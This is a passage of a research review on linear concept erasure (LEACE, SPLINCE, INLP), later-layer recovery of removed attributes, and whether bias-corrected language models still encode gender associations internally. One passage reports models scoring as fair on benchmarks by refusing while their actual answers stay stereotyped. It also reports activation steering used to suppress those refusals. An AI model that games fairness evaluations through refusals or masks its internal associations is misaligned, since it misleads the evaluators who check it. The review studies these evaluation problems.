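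Most of the damage to linear classifiers came from comparisons between faces that differed in the hidden attribute. These comparisons accounted for an AUC loss of 0.011 to 0.014 on average, and 0.031 to 0.039 in the most correlated third. A formula based on the factors $1-\beta$ and $1+\beta$, using only measurements from before the erasure, explained 92% to 96% of the variation in damage between pairs.

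Task-conditional LEACE avoided about two-thirds of this loss in the most correlated third of pairs, and leaked slightly less than LEACE among faces with the same task label. In the least correlated third, it did slightly worse on the task, probably because it can delete two directions where LEACE deletes one. Over all 85 pairs, the improvement on the task did not pass the statistical test the researchers had set in advance. The method therefore seems worthwhile mainly when the task and the group are strongly correlated.

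### Keeping the task signal

Another method keeps the original target of equal group means but protects the task. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, introduce an eraser now known as SPLINCE, which satisfies two conditions:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Z) = 0 \qquad \mathrm{Cov}(r(X), Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(X, Y)$$

SPLINCE is a linear transformation that meets two conditions. It makes the groups' means equal, and it preserves the representation's covariance with the task label $Y$, so the gap between the average engineer and the average nurse stays the same. Of all the linear transformations that meet both conditions, SPLINCE changes the representation least. No linear transformation can meet both if the task and the group differ along exactly the same direction.

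SPLINCE guarantees both equal group means and a task signal, so if $\beta$ isn't zero, it must leave the group linearly readable within at least one task label. In the example, engineers average 11.2 and nurses 4.8 on the one remaining number, so the gap between them has shrunk from 10 to 6.4. SPLINCE restores the original gap of 10 by multiplying the number by about 1.56, which also widens the gap between men and women in the same job from 6 to about 9.4.

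A developer who trains a new linear classifier on the result may gain nothing from this rescaling. Holstege and colleagues prove that erasers that delete the same directions lead to identical predictions if training doesn't penalize large weights. In the X-ray experiments, the AUC of retrained linear classifiers and attackers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLINCE and LEACE.

The choice matters more when the layers that read the representation stay fixed, as they usually do in a language model. Holstege and colleagues tested this on the last layer of Llama models, using sentence openings about people in various occupations. Each occupation had a stereotype score, for how strongly people stereotype it as male, and a factual score, for how far the word itself means a man (as "waiter" does, unlike "waitress"). They aimed to remove the stereotype and keep the factual meaning. In the original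 Llama 3 8B, each extra point multiplied the odds of "he" over "she" by 3.98 for the stereotype score and 19.02 for the factual score. LEACE reduced these factors to 0.88 and 7.68, and SPLINCE to 0.82 and 13.43. A factor of 1 means no influence, so both methods removed the stereotype's effect and slightly reversed it, but SPLINCE kept more of the factual meaning. In two Llama 2 models, SPLINCE increased the effect of the factual score, from 15.71 to 24.27 in the smaller one.

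SPLINCE has done less well in other settings. Holstege and colleagues report that it sometimes fails in a model's middle layers. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, compared erasers by measuring accuracy on the combination of task label and hidden attribute where it was lowest. On short biographies, this accuracy was 78.8% before erasure, 59.5% after LEACE and 59.0% after SPLINCE. When they first trained a transformation to separate the task from the hidden attribute, accuracy was about 81.5% after either eraser. Much of the loss therefore came from how the model had mixed the two. But a better starting representation does not remove the conflict, because the proof applies to whatever representation the eraser produces.

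## Do later layers rebuild a removed attribute, and do they use what remains?

Most erasers edit a single layer, and a standard audit tests the representation at that layer. But later layers may reconstruct the group from information the eraser missed, and the output may or may not depend on that reconstruction.

### How a later layer can recover an attribute

A language model keeps a separate representation for each word of a text. Every layer updates these representations by copying information between words (attention) and by transforming each word's representation separately. If an eraser removed all information about gender from every word at one layer, no later layer could recover it, because of the data-processing inequality. In practice, erasers leave some information behind. After linear erasure, the representation of "Maria" may still identify the name. A later layer that links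 names to genders can then restore the gender in a form that a linear probe detects.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether later layers rebuild a removed attribute in BERT, which has 12 layers. The researchers used INLP to remove information about words' parts of speech from one layer, let the rest of the network run, and trained new probes on every later layer. These probes scored only 6 to 13 points lower than in the unedited model after removal from any of the first seven layers, but 17 to 46 points lower after removal from the upper layers.

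Those figures are for words that BERT could see. For hidden words, which BERT learns to guess from context, later probes were only 33% to 42% accurate after removal from the second layer, not far above the 32% achieved by always guessing the same answer. A visible word's identity largely determines its part of speech, so later layers can easily recover it. Gender is probably easy to recover from a visible name or pronoun for the same reason, although the study tested only linguistic properties.

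### When the output recovers

When researchers ablate a component (remove it to see whether the output changes), the output often changes less than they expected. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated layers one at a time in a 7-billion-parameter language model, using 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced a layer's output with its output on unrelated prompts, then measured how much each of the other layers raised or lowered the score of the model's original answer.

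Ablating an attention layer often caused a later one to raise the top answer's score more than before. Some late layers that normally lower that score also lowered it less. At middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the lost score.

After an ablation, the score can recover because later components oppose it less, even if none of them rebuilds what was removed. Suppose one component adds 1 point to an answer's score and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. Such opposition seems common. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) cites a study of 18 models in which the contributions against the predicted word were typically seven times as large as those in its favour.

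Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer, and found that models from several families partly compensated for the loss. The amount of compensation varied widely from word to word, and sometimes a model overcompensated and predicted better than it had when intact. Part of the effect came from normalization, a step that divides the representation by its size. Ablation usually makes the representation smaller, so the division magnifies whatever remains. By a rough estimate, normalization alone made up for around 30% of a head's contribution.

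When parts of a model are ablated, other components sometimes contribute more. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that ablating ten heads in GPT-2 XL triggered 0.97 points of compensation, of which 0.51 came from remaining components that now supported the answer more strongly. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) also reports compensation in an image model, and finds that it depends on what the ablated block computed rather than on the size of the disturbance.

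None of these studies examined a social attribute. They also measured effects on outputs, not whether a probe could recover the lost information in a later layer. McGrath and colleagues list the return of internal features as an open question.

### Signals that later layers rebuilt

*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) comes closer to answering it. The study used Pythia-70M, a very small language model, and a probe that distinguished memorised text from other text. Removing the probe's direction at the fourth layer reduced the gap between the two kinds of text there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the gap had partly recovered by the sixth layer. The model also kept reciting the memorised text, and each word's probability fell by at most about 11%.

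Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, measured a much more complete recovery, in merged models. To merge two fine-tuned versions of a model, a developer adds both sets of weight changes to the original. The merged model's representation usually differs slightly from what simple addition would predict, and Zhu studied that difference:

$$I = h_{AB} - h_A - h_B + h_0$$

Here $h_{AB}$ is the merged model's representation at some layer, $h_A$ and $h_B$ are those of the two fine-tuned versions, and $h_0$ is that of the original. If one number in the representation is 10 in the original, 13 in one fine-tuned version and 12 in the other, adding both changes to the original predicts 10 + 3 + 2 = 15. If the merged model has 16, the difference is 1, and erasing it means setting the number to 15.

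| Depth of erasure, in a 28-layer model | Size of the difference at the end, relative to the original |
|---|---|
| 3 | 100% |
| 8 | 99% |
| 14 | 94% |
| 20 | 84% |

The remaining layers rebuilt most of the difference even after late erasure. Erasure at depths 3 and 8 had almost no effect on the outputs, but erasure at depths 20 and 25 still made them more like the additive prediction.

The difference came back because every later layer still had the merged weights, which produced it again. An eraser that edits gender information in one layer also leaves the later weights unchanged, so gender information could return in the same way. But this is only an analogy, because Zhu erased a mismatch between four models rather than a concept.

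### Relearning through retraining

Further training can also restore a removed concept. In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned a small version of BERT to label the names of people, places and organisations. They switched off the half of its neurons that responded most distinctively to place names. The model's F1 score, which is 1 for perfect labelling, fell from 0.937 to 0.034. After two passes of retraining on the same task, it rose to 0.915. Place names had been most prominent in the top layer, but after retraining they were most prominent two layers lower, often in neurons that had already responded to related words.

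The retraining data contained labelled place names, which makes the speed of this recovery less surprising. The deleted neurons were also not always especially important. In a small version of GPT-2, deleting them lowered F1 only from 0.434 to 0.385, while deleting the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

*LEACE* provides similar evidence for gender. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's representations of biographies and ran an existing profession classifier on the result. The typical gap between its recognition rates for women and men in the same profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased representations, its accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158, about two-thirds of the way back. The retrained classifier probably picked up gender differences within professions, which can remain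 even when the overall means for women and men are equal.

### Erasing at every layer

Concept scrubbing is meant to stop later layers from restoring a removed concept. Belrose and colleagues fit LEACE to the first layer's input and apply it, run the edited representations through that layer, fit a new eraser to the output, and repeat this through the last layer. They fit the erasers in order because each one changes the input to later layers, so erasers fitted to the unedited model could miss part of the concept. INLP is unsuitable for this because it deletes so many directions that using it at several layers turns the model's output into gibberish.

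Researchers scrubbed part-of-speech information from seven language models and measured how many bits each model then needed to encode a byte of text. Fewer bits mean better predictions. The table shows results for four of the models, along with results from erasing random directions instead and from a baseline that predicts each word only from how common it is.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions erased | Parts of speech scrubbed | Word frequency only |
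|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues conclude that language models rely heavily on linear information about parts of speech. The comparison with random directions supports this, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret. After scrubbing, three of the four Pythia models predicted text worse than a model that uses only word frequencies would. Missing information can't fully explain that, because a model with no information about context could still guess by frequency. Scrubbing probably also gave the later layers inputs unlike any in their training.

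Scrubbing, like LEACE at a single layer, leaves nonlinear traces of the concept, which limits its use as a correction for bias. Belrose and colleagues also warn that a model trained under scrubbing might learn to encode a protected attribute nonlinearly. The scrubbing results concern grammar, which nearly every sentence requires, so they do not establish what scrubbing gender would do to a model's stereotypes or general ability.

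### Testing use by removal

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing to test whether a network uses the information a probe detects. They remove an attribute from a representation and check whether the model gets worse at its own task. Removing any information can hurt performance, so they add two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the correct labels back to the model and retrains the last step, to see whether the missing attribute accounts for the damage.

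In BERT's last layer, a linear probe could tell whether a word began a phrase 85% of the time, while always giving the same answer would have been right 59% of the time. Removing this information barely changed BERT's accuracy at predicting visible words, which went from 94.0% to 94.2%. Removing part-of-speech information reduced accuracy sharply. Across six linguistic properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing the property, though six is a small sample.

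Whether an attribute counts as used also depends on the layer. Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers harmed its predictions of hidden words more than removing it from other layers. So the network may have stopped using this information before the last layer, even though a probe could still find it there.

These experiments used INLP, which removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions to erase grammatical roles such as subject and object. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated part of the work with erasers that remove at most 45 dimensions. The table compares the original INLP results with the 2025 paper's LEACE results. BERT's accuracy before any removal was 94.1%.

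| Property removed | INLP | Same number of random directions | LEACE | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad part of speech | 61.9% | 89.7% | 90.2% | 94.0% |
| Detailed part of speech | 12.3% | 56.5% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Grammatical role | 7.1% | 12.3% | 86.8% | 93.7% |

BERT uses all three properties, but much less than the first experiments suggested. For broad parts of speech, the loss shrank from 32 points to 4. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties, so INLP alone would have given no evidence that BERT used those two.

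### How removal can suggest use where there is none

A probe for gender can rely partly on profession, and a more precise eraser does not solve this problem. Kumar and colleagues prove that it can happen even when gender features alone would let the probe classify everyone correctly. If gender and profession are correlated among the borderline cases, using both separates those cases by a wider margin, which standard training favours.

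Suppose a representation has one number for profession, 1 for engineers and −1 for nurses, and one for gender, 2 for men and −2 for women. A probe that adds 0.6 times the profession number to 0.8 times the gender number identifies everyone's gender correctly. Removing the probe's direction changes the profession number from 1 to −0.32 for male engineers and from −1 to 0.32 for female nurses. A classifier that uses only the profession number, and labels everyone above zero an engineer, then gets both groups wrong.

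Amnesic probing would wrongly suggest that this classifier had used gender. The controls might not reveal the mistake, because removing one random direction from a representation with hundreds of numbers would do little harm, and giving gender back would let a retrained classifier recover the right professions. LEACE can cause the same error, since it also mixes gender into profession when the two are correlated.

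Kumar and colleagues demonstrated the problem on tweets. The tasks were to detect mentions of other users and to classify sentiment, and the attributes to remove were gender and race. They trained each classifier on examples from a single group, so it could not learn a link between group and task, and INLP should not have affected its accuracy. But whenever group and task were correlated in the data used for removal, accuracy eventually fell below 60% (chance is 50%).

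### Readable or not, used or not

If the group is still readable after the correction and ablating it changes the output, the group probably still has some influence. But ablation shows only whether an attribute matters, not how. For example, ablating gender would affect both a justified "he" for a king and a stereotyped "he" for a salesperson.

Looking at which outputs change gives a better idea of how a model used the removed attribute. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from hidden words, BERT's accuracy on words such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while its accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say". BERT had evidently used parts of speech mainly to decide where grammatical words belong. For gender, the equivalent is to test the two kinds of "he" separately, as Veloso and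 Schütze did.

If a group can still be read from a model's representation but removing it doesn't change the outputs tested, its readability is poor evidence that a correction failed for those outputs. The unchanged outputs are also weak evidence that the model ignores the group, since later layers may compensate for the removal. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* concludes that, for memorised text, the directions a probe reads are separate from those that produce the recitation, but the signal had partly returned by the sixth layer, so the rebuilt part may have contributed to the recitation. Information that one model doesn't use can also matter to someone who trains another classifier on the same representation or wants to infer people's group from it.

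A correction can also pass its audit and still fail, because outputs can depend on the group even when a probe can't detect it. Either the probe was too weak or the information reached the output by another route. Kumar and colleagues show how this can arise in adversarial training, which adjusts a representation until a probe fails. A gender probe can be 50% accurate and a profession classifier 100% accurate on each of two representations, even though only one mixes gender into the profession score. Training can favour the one that mixes in gender because it separates the professions by a wider margin.

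To detect such reliance, they compare accuracy on people who go against the correlation, such as female engineers and male nurses:

$$\text{spuriousness} = \left|1 - \frac{\text{accuracy of the classifier}}{\text{accuracy of a classifier that does not use the group}}\right|$$

If the classifier classifies 60% of these people correctly and the comparison classifier 80%, the score is 0.25. On the tweets labelled by gender and by race, adversarial training did not significantly reduce this score. The test works without a probe, but it requires a comparison classifier known not to use the group.

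The strongest evidence for a correction is that several kinds of probe fail to detect the group and the outputs don't change with it. Simai and colleagues provide the first half of this evidence for biographies, where several kinds of probe predicted gender little better than a constant guess. Both tests apply only to the weights tested, so a developer who later fine-tunes the model has to repeat them, particularly if the new data contain the association that the correction removed.

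## Do models trained to give unbiased answers still hold the associations inside?

Developers of language models mostly correct the models' answers, by fine-tuning on examples of the responses they want. That training doesn't specify how a model should represent groups internally, so a model can do well in training by losing a stereotyped association or by keeping it and giving it less influence on the answer. To find out which happens, researchers compare expressed bias, which is visible in outputs, with encoded bias, which they measure in internal representations. One of the first comparisons found that the two could change in opposite directions.

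### Shortcuts that became easier to read

*Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studies dataset shortcuts unrelated to social groups. In one task, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. In the training data, the answer is usually yes when the second sentence uses only words from the first, so a model can learn to answer yes whenever the words overlap. That rule fails on a pair such as "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

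The tested corrections rely on a second, weaker model that learns the shortcut. The main model then learns less from examples that the weak model already gets right. On overlapping pairs where the right answer was no, ordinary fine-tuned BERT was right 38.9% of the time, and the best corrected version 75.3%.

They then trained a linear probe to tell from each model's representation whether the words of a pair overlapped. Their score, compression, is based on description length. It is the number of bits needed to send the labels without the probe divided by the number needed with it, so at a compression of 4, sending 1,000 labels takes 250 bits instead of 1,000. BERT scored 1.9 before any fine-tuning and 3.2 after ordinary fine-tuning. Every corrected version scored between 3.6 and 4.9, and the two that gave the best answers had the highest compression.

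The researchers repeated this for seven combinations of shortcut and dataset. In six, the models that resisted the shortcut better also tended to encode it in a form that was easier to extract. But each correlation is based on only six to eight models, and none of the seven would be significant at the usual 5% level by itself. On one other dataset, two corrected versions resisted the overlap shortcut better than ordinary BERT and had slightly lower compression. The evidence from varying the strength of a single correction is more convincing, because the shortcut became easier to extract as the correction became stronger.

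### Why training against a shortcut may sharpen it

*Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (Lyu, Li and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern and proposes that it occurs because these corrections change how the answer depends on the shortcut without penalising the network for representing it. This explains why a shortcut would stay readable, but not why it would become more readable.

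The arithmetic of one correction suggests a possible reason. Debiased focal loss, the method whose strength Mendelson and Belinkov varied, multiplies each example's training penalty by

$$(1 - p_b)^{\gamma}$$

where $p_b$ is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct answer and $\gamma$ sets the strength. Suppose the answer is yes for 90 of 100 overlapping pairs, and the weak model gives yes a probability of 90% for all of them. With $\gamma = 1$, the 90 ordinary pairs have a weight of 0.1 each and the 10 exceptions a weight of 0.9 each. Both sets add up to 9, so overlap no longer predicts the answer. With $\gamma = 2$, the totals are 0.9 and 8.1. Overlap now predicts "no" nine times out of ten, and the main model does better in training if it detects overlap reliably. The test on overlapping pairs would not reveal this reversal, since it contained only pairs for which "no"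 was correct.

This can't be the whole explanation. Another correction, called product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities during training and shouldn't reverse the link, yet it also raised compression, to between 3.6 and 4.2. Perhaps a network must compare the two sentences word by word to get the exceptions right, which also makes overlap easy to read from the network. Something similar could happen with gender, since a model that learns to write "they" about a nurse and "she" about a queen has to distinguish words that imply gender from words that only suggest it.

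Corrections don't always sharpen the model's representation of a shortcut, though. Lyu and colleagues added a penalty that pulls together the representations of examples that have the same answer but differ in the shortcut, and pushes apart those of examples that share the shortcut but have different answers. A probe then detected overlap 85.4% of the time, compared with 88.8% in ordinary BERT and 90.4% to 93.3% after three earlier corrections. The model also did better than models with those earlier corrections on test sets built so that the shortcuts fail.

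### The same comparison for gender

Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) made the comparison for gender in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, to predict professions from the web biographies in Bias in Bios, and changed the training data in three ways. Oversampling repeats examples until each profession has as many women as men. Subsampling discards examples to reach the same balance. Scrubbing deletes first names and words such as "she" and "husband".

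The measure of expressed bias was the correlation, across professions, between the gap in women's and men's recognition rates and the share of women in the profession. A high value means that the predictions follow the stereotype. The measure of encoded bias was the compression of a probe that predicted the gender of the person described.

They added a test for what they call superficial debiasing. They froze everything except the last layer, retrained that layer on the original, unbalanced data, and checked whether the bias returned.

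| Training data | Gender compression | Expressed bias | Expressed bias after retraining the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Oversampled | 8.52 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Subsampled | 3.57 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Scrubbed | 1.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Subsampling produced by far the fairest answers but hardly changed how easily a probe could find gender in the representations. Retraining the last layer on the original data removed most of the improvement. In another experiment, the researchers used subsampled data to train only the last layer of a RoBERTa model that they had not fine-tuned. Expressed bias was just 0.15 even though the representations could not have changed, so the last layer alone can evidently produce much fairer answers.

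Retraining on unbalanced data is a harsh test because it teaches the new layer the pattern that the correction removed. It therefore measures how easily somebody could bring the bias back, rather than how the corrected model behaves. The two differed in the scrubbed model, which encoded gender least and regained almost no bias, but whose expressed bias had never fallen much. Among the biography models, compression explained about 5% of the variation in this measure of bias before retraining and 30% afterwards.

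Compression matched expressed bias much more closely in a second task, where the models had to decide whom a pronoun refers to in sentences such as "The physician hired the secretary because she was busy". Expressed bias was the difference in performance between sentences that fit a stereotype and sentences that contradict it. Adding copies of the training examples with male people changed to female ones cut this difference from 6.63 points to 2.30 and compression from 1.98 to 1.50. After retraining, the difference rose only to 3.67. Across models, compression explained 82% of the variation in expressed bias.

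So Orgad and colleagues did not find that debiasing generally strengthens the encoding. Some of their methods raised it and others lowered it.

*Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (Zakizadeh and Pilehvar, 2025) reports similarly mixed results for corrections applied to a language model before task-specific training. In BERT-base, extra training with a higher dropout rate (which randomly switches off more of the network) improved the scores on all three bias benchmarks. But the compression of gender in the last layer rose from 23.47 to 24.63, a small increase of about 5% in only one model.

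The largest change, though, was a drop in last-layer compression, from 23.08 in the standard BERT-large to 11.98 in a version trained from the start on text with altered gendered words. Training the standard model further on the same kind of text lowered it only to 20.34. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that corrections should begin in pretraining. They also found that fine-tuning a model to predict professions, with no attempt at debiasing, greatly reduced the gender information in its representations.

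### Identical prompts for both measurements

Several earlier studies found little correlation between encoded and expressed bias, but they often measured the two with different texts and definitions of bias. *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias* (Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues, 2026) used the same prompts for both. Each prompt made one neutral statement about an unspecified person, such as "My friend is a nurse". The prompts covered 14 professions and 16 sports, along with months, languages, diseases and colours, which should have little to do with gender. The study tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and gemma-7b-it.

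To measure expressed bias, the researchers generated 60 continuations for each profession or other item, and a larger language model labelled each one female, male or neutral from explicit cues such as pronouns. With $F$, $M$ and $N$ as the three counts,

$$\text{bias} = \frac{F - M}{F + M + N}$$

A set of items is polarised if some lean female and others male. The polarisation score is the average distance of the items' biases from their mean, $\mu$, divided by $1 + |\mu|$. If nurses have a bias of 0.7 and electricians −0.9, the mean is −0.1, each is 0.8 away from it, and the polarisation score is 0.8/1.1, or 0.73. A model that wrote "he" about everybody would score zero, because it would treat all professions alike.

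The researchers measured encoded bias by taking the representation of the prompt's last word at each layer and calculating how far it lay along a gender direction, which they had built from word pairs such as "man" and "woman". Encoded polarisation is the spread of these values across professions, relative to the typical size of the representations. For comparison, the researchers calculated the same spread along 200 random directions.

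They then fine-tuned the models on over 12,000 examples from five datasets about gender bias and stereotypes. General abilities stayed about the same. The bias score for electricians in Llama moved from −0.90 to −0.17. Professions and sports came closer to the control topics in all three models, though less so in Mistral. Encoded polarisation also fell, but for professions and sports it stayed above the range for random directions.

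Part of the improvement in answers may have come from neutral wording. A score of −0.90 means that male continuations outnumbered female ones by 54 out of 60, and a score of −0.17 means they did so by about 10. A model could move from the first score to the second by writing "they" in most continuations and "he" in the rest. The researchers did see more neutral text after fine-tuning, and they treat it the same as an equal mix of men and women. That is reasonable for measuring outputs, but it hides what happens when the model does mention gender.

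The correlation results fit this reading. Before fine-tuning, the professions that leaned most towards "woman" inside the model were also those it most often described as female, from the earliest layers on. For the control topics, the correlation was near zero. After fine-tuning, the correlation for professions was slightly lower but still high, and the fine-tuned model's representations matched the original model's outputs about as well as the original representations had. Fine-tuning had made the differences between professions smaller but left their order largely intact, and the correlation stayed high because it compares only rankings.

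A correlation doesn't show that the model uses the gender direction, so the researchers removed it from every representation while Llama generated text. In the model before fine-tuning, this lowered polarisation for professions from 0.44 to 0.08, about as much as fine-tuning did. They also instructed the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s, in keeping with that era's gender roles. Polarisation rose again to 0.39, and removing the gender direction lowered it to 0.11.

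These results are good evidence that information along this direction survives fine-tuning and affects the text. They are weaker evidence about stereotypes, because removing the direction would probably also disturb a justified "she" after "queen". The prompts included no such words, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The 1950s instruction is also an odd attack, because it asks for stereotypes. A novelist might want that answer, and a model could give it accurately without stereotyping anyone in ordinary use.

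The tests on more realistic tasks matter more, because the model wasn't asked for stereotypes. When it wrote short reading texts for learners of English, about a nurse or an electrician for example, fine-tuning reduced polarisation from 0.28 to 0.08. When it wrote stories, such as a bedtime story about a nurse, fine-tuning did not reduce expressed bias at all, but removing the gender direction did. The remaining association clearly affected the stories, even though the request was a normal one, and a developer who had checked only short continuations would have missed it.

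It is unclear how far alignment training in general makes a model's outputs differ from its internal representations. In *Investigating How LLMs Propagate Female Stereotypes*, Valderrey Nuñez and Bloem (2026) compared outputs with representations in BERT and two versions of Llama 2. They found the closest agreement in the version trained to follow instructions (a correlation of 0.55). If such training mainly hid stereotypes, the agreement should be weaker in that version.

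### When refusals count as fairness

A model can also get a good score by refusing to answer. Suppose a benchmark asks 100 questions that invite a biased choice. The model refuses 90 and gives a stereotyped answer to 9 of the other 10. If a refusal counts as fair, the model is 91% fair, though 90% of its actual answers are stereotyped. Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2026), in *Silenced Biases*, argue that common evaluations mistakenly count refusals as fair. The researchers steer models' internal activations to make refusals less likely, ask the questions again, and find unfair preferences that the refusals had concealed. The steering may affect more than the decision to refuse, so these preferences may differ from those of the unaltered models.

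*Redirected, Not Removed* (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scoring only the answers. The researchers, who work for the AI security vendor Enkrypt AI, gave about 45,000 prompts to seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. When asked to choose which of two groups should have some authority or resource, the models refused 16.1% of the time on average, and 98% of the answers they did give followed the stereotype. When asked to complete a sentence, they refused 9.7% of the time, and 81.5% of answers followed the stereotype.

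In a fill-in-the-blank task, models refused 13.6% of prompts that linked a race with something negative, such as crime, but only 3.4% of those that linked one with something positive. For caste, the rates were 8.7% and 1.0%. But the models answered most prompts of both kinds. When they did answer, they almost always chose the stereotyped group, so they usually linked a low caste with "polluted" and a high caste with "pure".

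In the averages above, direct questions produced more stereotyped answers than indirect ones. These averages don't support the claim in the paper's summary that models go against stereotypes when a question is direct and reproduce them when it is indirect. Some individual results do support it. For example, when asked which of two scenarios was more plausible, Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the stereotyped one only 15.6% of the time. The study shows that the type of task matters, but it examined only outputs, so it can't show what the models encode.

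The same limit applies to other tests based on indirect questions. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (2024) found no bias in GPT-4 on three existing benchmarks but found stereotyped associations using tests adapted from psychology. *Guilt by Association* (2026) asked nine models to guess the gender of a person in a short text. When the text mentioned something people associate with women, the share of "female" guesses rose from 14.2% to 34.8%, even when the person was only indirectly connected to it. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that some of this implicit bias shrinks when models reason before they answer. These results are evidence of expressed bias that other tests missed. To tell whether the bias is "inside" the models in any further sense, researchers have to examine the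 models' representations.

### Female in the middle layers, male in the answer

Models that process both images and text can describe people in neutral words and still favor one gender when asked to guess. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) showed four such models over 800 generated images of people working in 15 occupations, with no visible face or other sign of gender. When asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the models almost always used neutral words. When asked to guess whether the person was male or female, all four usually said male, even for most jobs that women mainly do. Although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women, the models called the hairdresser male in 88% to 97% of the images. Makeup artists were the only occupation that every model mostly called female.

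To see what each model encoded, the researchers translated its representation of each small image patch into the space where it represents words. For each patch, they found the 20 nearest words in a list with equal numbers of male and female terms, and scored the balance between the two genders. They then averaged the scores of the patches that leaned most strongly male or female. This method needs no training. The score was near zero for scenes without people, and in a scene with a man and a woman, it correctly distinguished them.

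For firefighters and construction workers, the representations leaned male throughout the network. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers, but the lean collapsed towards the last layer and the models mostly answered male. The researchers never saw a male lean inside followed by a female answer. The middle-layer signal can affect the answer, since removing a gender direction from those layers made "female" answers rarer and adding a female direction turned a male answer into a female one. Adding a random direction of the same size did not have that effect.

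The female signal also faded in the late layers of one model before its instruction training, though less sharply. The researchers conclude that alignment amplifies the pattern but doesn't create it, so it would be wrong to describe this as a stereotype that alignment has hidden. The answer "male" for a hairdresser also isn't a correction, because it replaces the stereotype that hairdressers are women with the assumption that an unknown person is a man. The closest thing to a correction is the neutral wording of the open descriptions, which disappeared when the question ruled it out.

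The model's internal gender leaning also changed with cues unrelated to the work. A pink hat roughly halved the male leaning for construction workers, and pink scrubs, compared with blue ones, more than doubled the female leaning for nurses. If a company reuses the model's representations to search or rank images, the neutral wording of its answers offers no protection against this bias.

### Which studies found an association

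A language model has to represent gender to work out whom a pronoun refers to. *Gender bias and stereotypes in Large Language Models* (2023) tested this with sentences in which names such as Mary and John made the answer clear. Four models followed the names 97% to 99% of the time, even when the answer went against a stereotype about the person's job. They relied on the stereotypes only when there were no such clues. Limisiewicz and colleagues note that in German, Czech and Russian, gender also affects the forms of many other words. The conclusions a study of encoded gender can support therefore depend on the labels it gives its probe, or on what it compares.

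| Study | What the measure detects | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Mendelson and Belinkov | Whether two sentences share words | A dataset shortcut |
| Orgad and colleagues, biographies | The gender of the person described | The category |
| Orgad and colleagues, pronoun task | The stereotyped gender of a profession | An association |
| Zakizadeh and Pilehvar | The gender of the person described | The category |
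| Bouchouchi and colleagues | Whether "nurse" lies closer to "woman" than "electrician" does | An association |
| Marin-Llobet and colleagues | Whether a faceless worker resembles male or female words | An association |

The biographies contain words like "she" and "his", so a probe can identify gender just by finding them. Orgad and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa with random weights, which had learned nothing about men, women or jobs. Its gender compression was 5.61, higher than the 4.12 of the model fine-tuned on the original data. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar allow for this by counting gender information as bias only when it exceeds the amount in a random network. But a trained model that is only better at recognising names and pronouns would also exceed that amount.

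In the pronoun task, the probe had to predict whether people see a profession as male or female. The pronouns in the sentences were hidden and the professions were not in its training data, so it could succeed only if the model linked professions with gender. This may be one reason compression tracked expressed bias much better there than in the biographies, although the tasks also differed in other ways.

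Other probes are harder to classify. Tumurchuluun and colleagues trained theirs to separate stereotyped answers from factual ones, but the stereotyped answer was always wrong in the scenes they used, so a probe that detected wrong answers of any kind could also have scored well. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026) found that probes could usually predict from a model's internal states whether it would choose a stereotyped answer. This is expected, because those states produce the answer, and it provides little evidence about whether associations remain when the answer is unbiased.

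### From "still encoded" to "not corrected"

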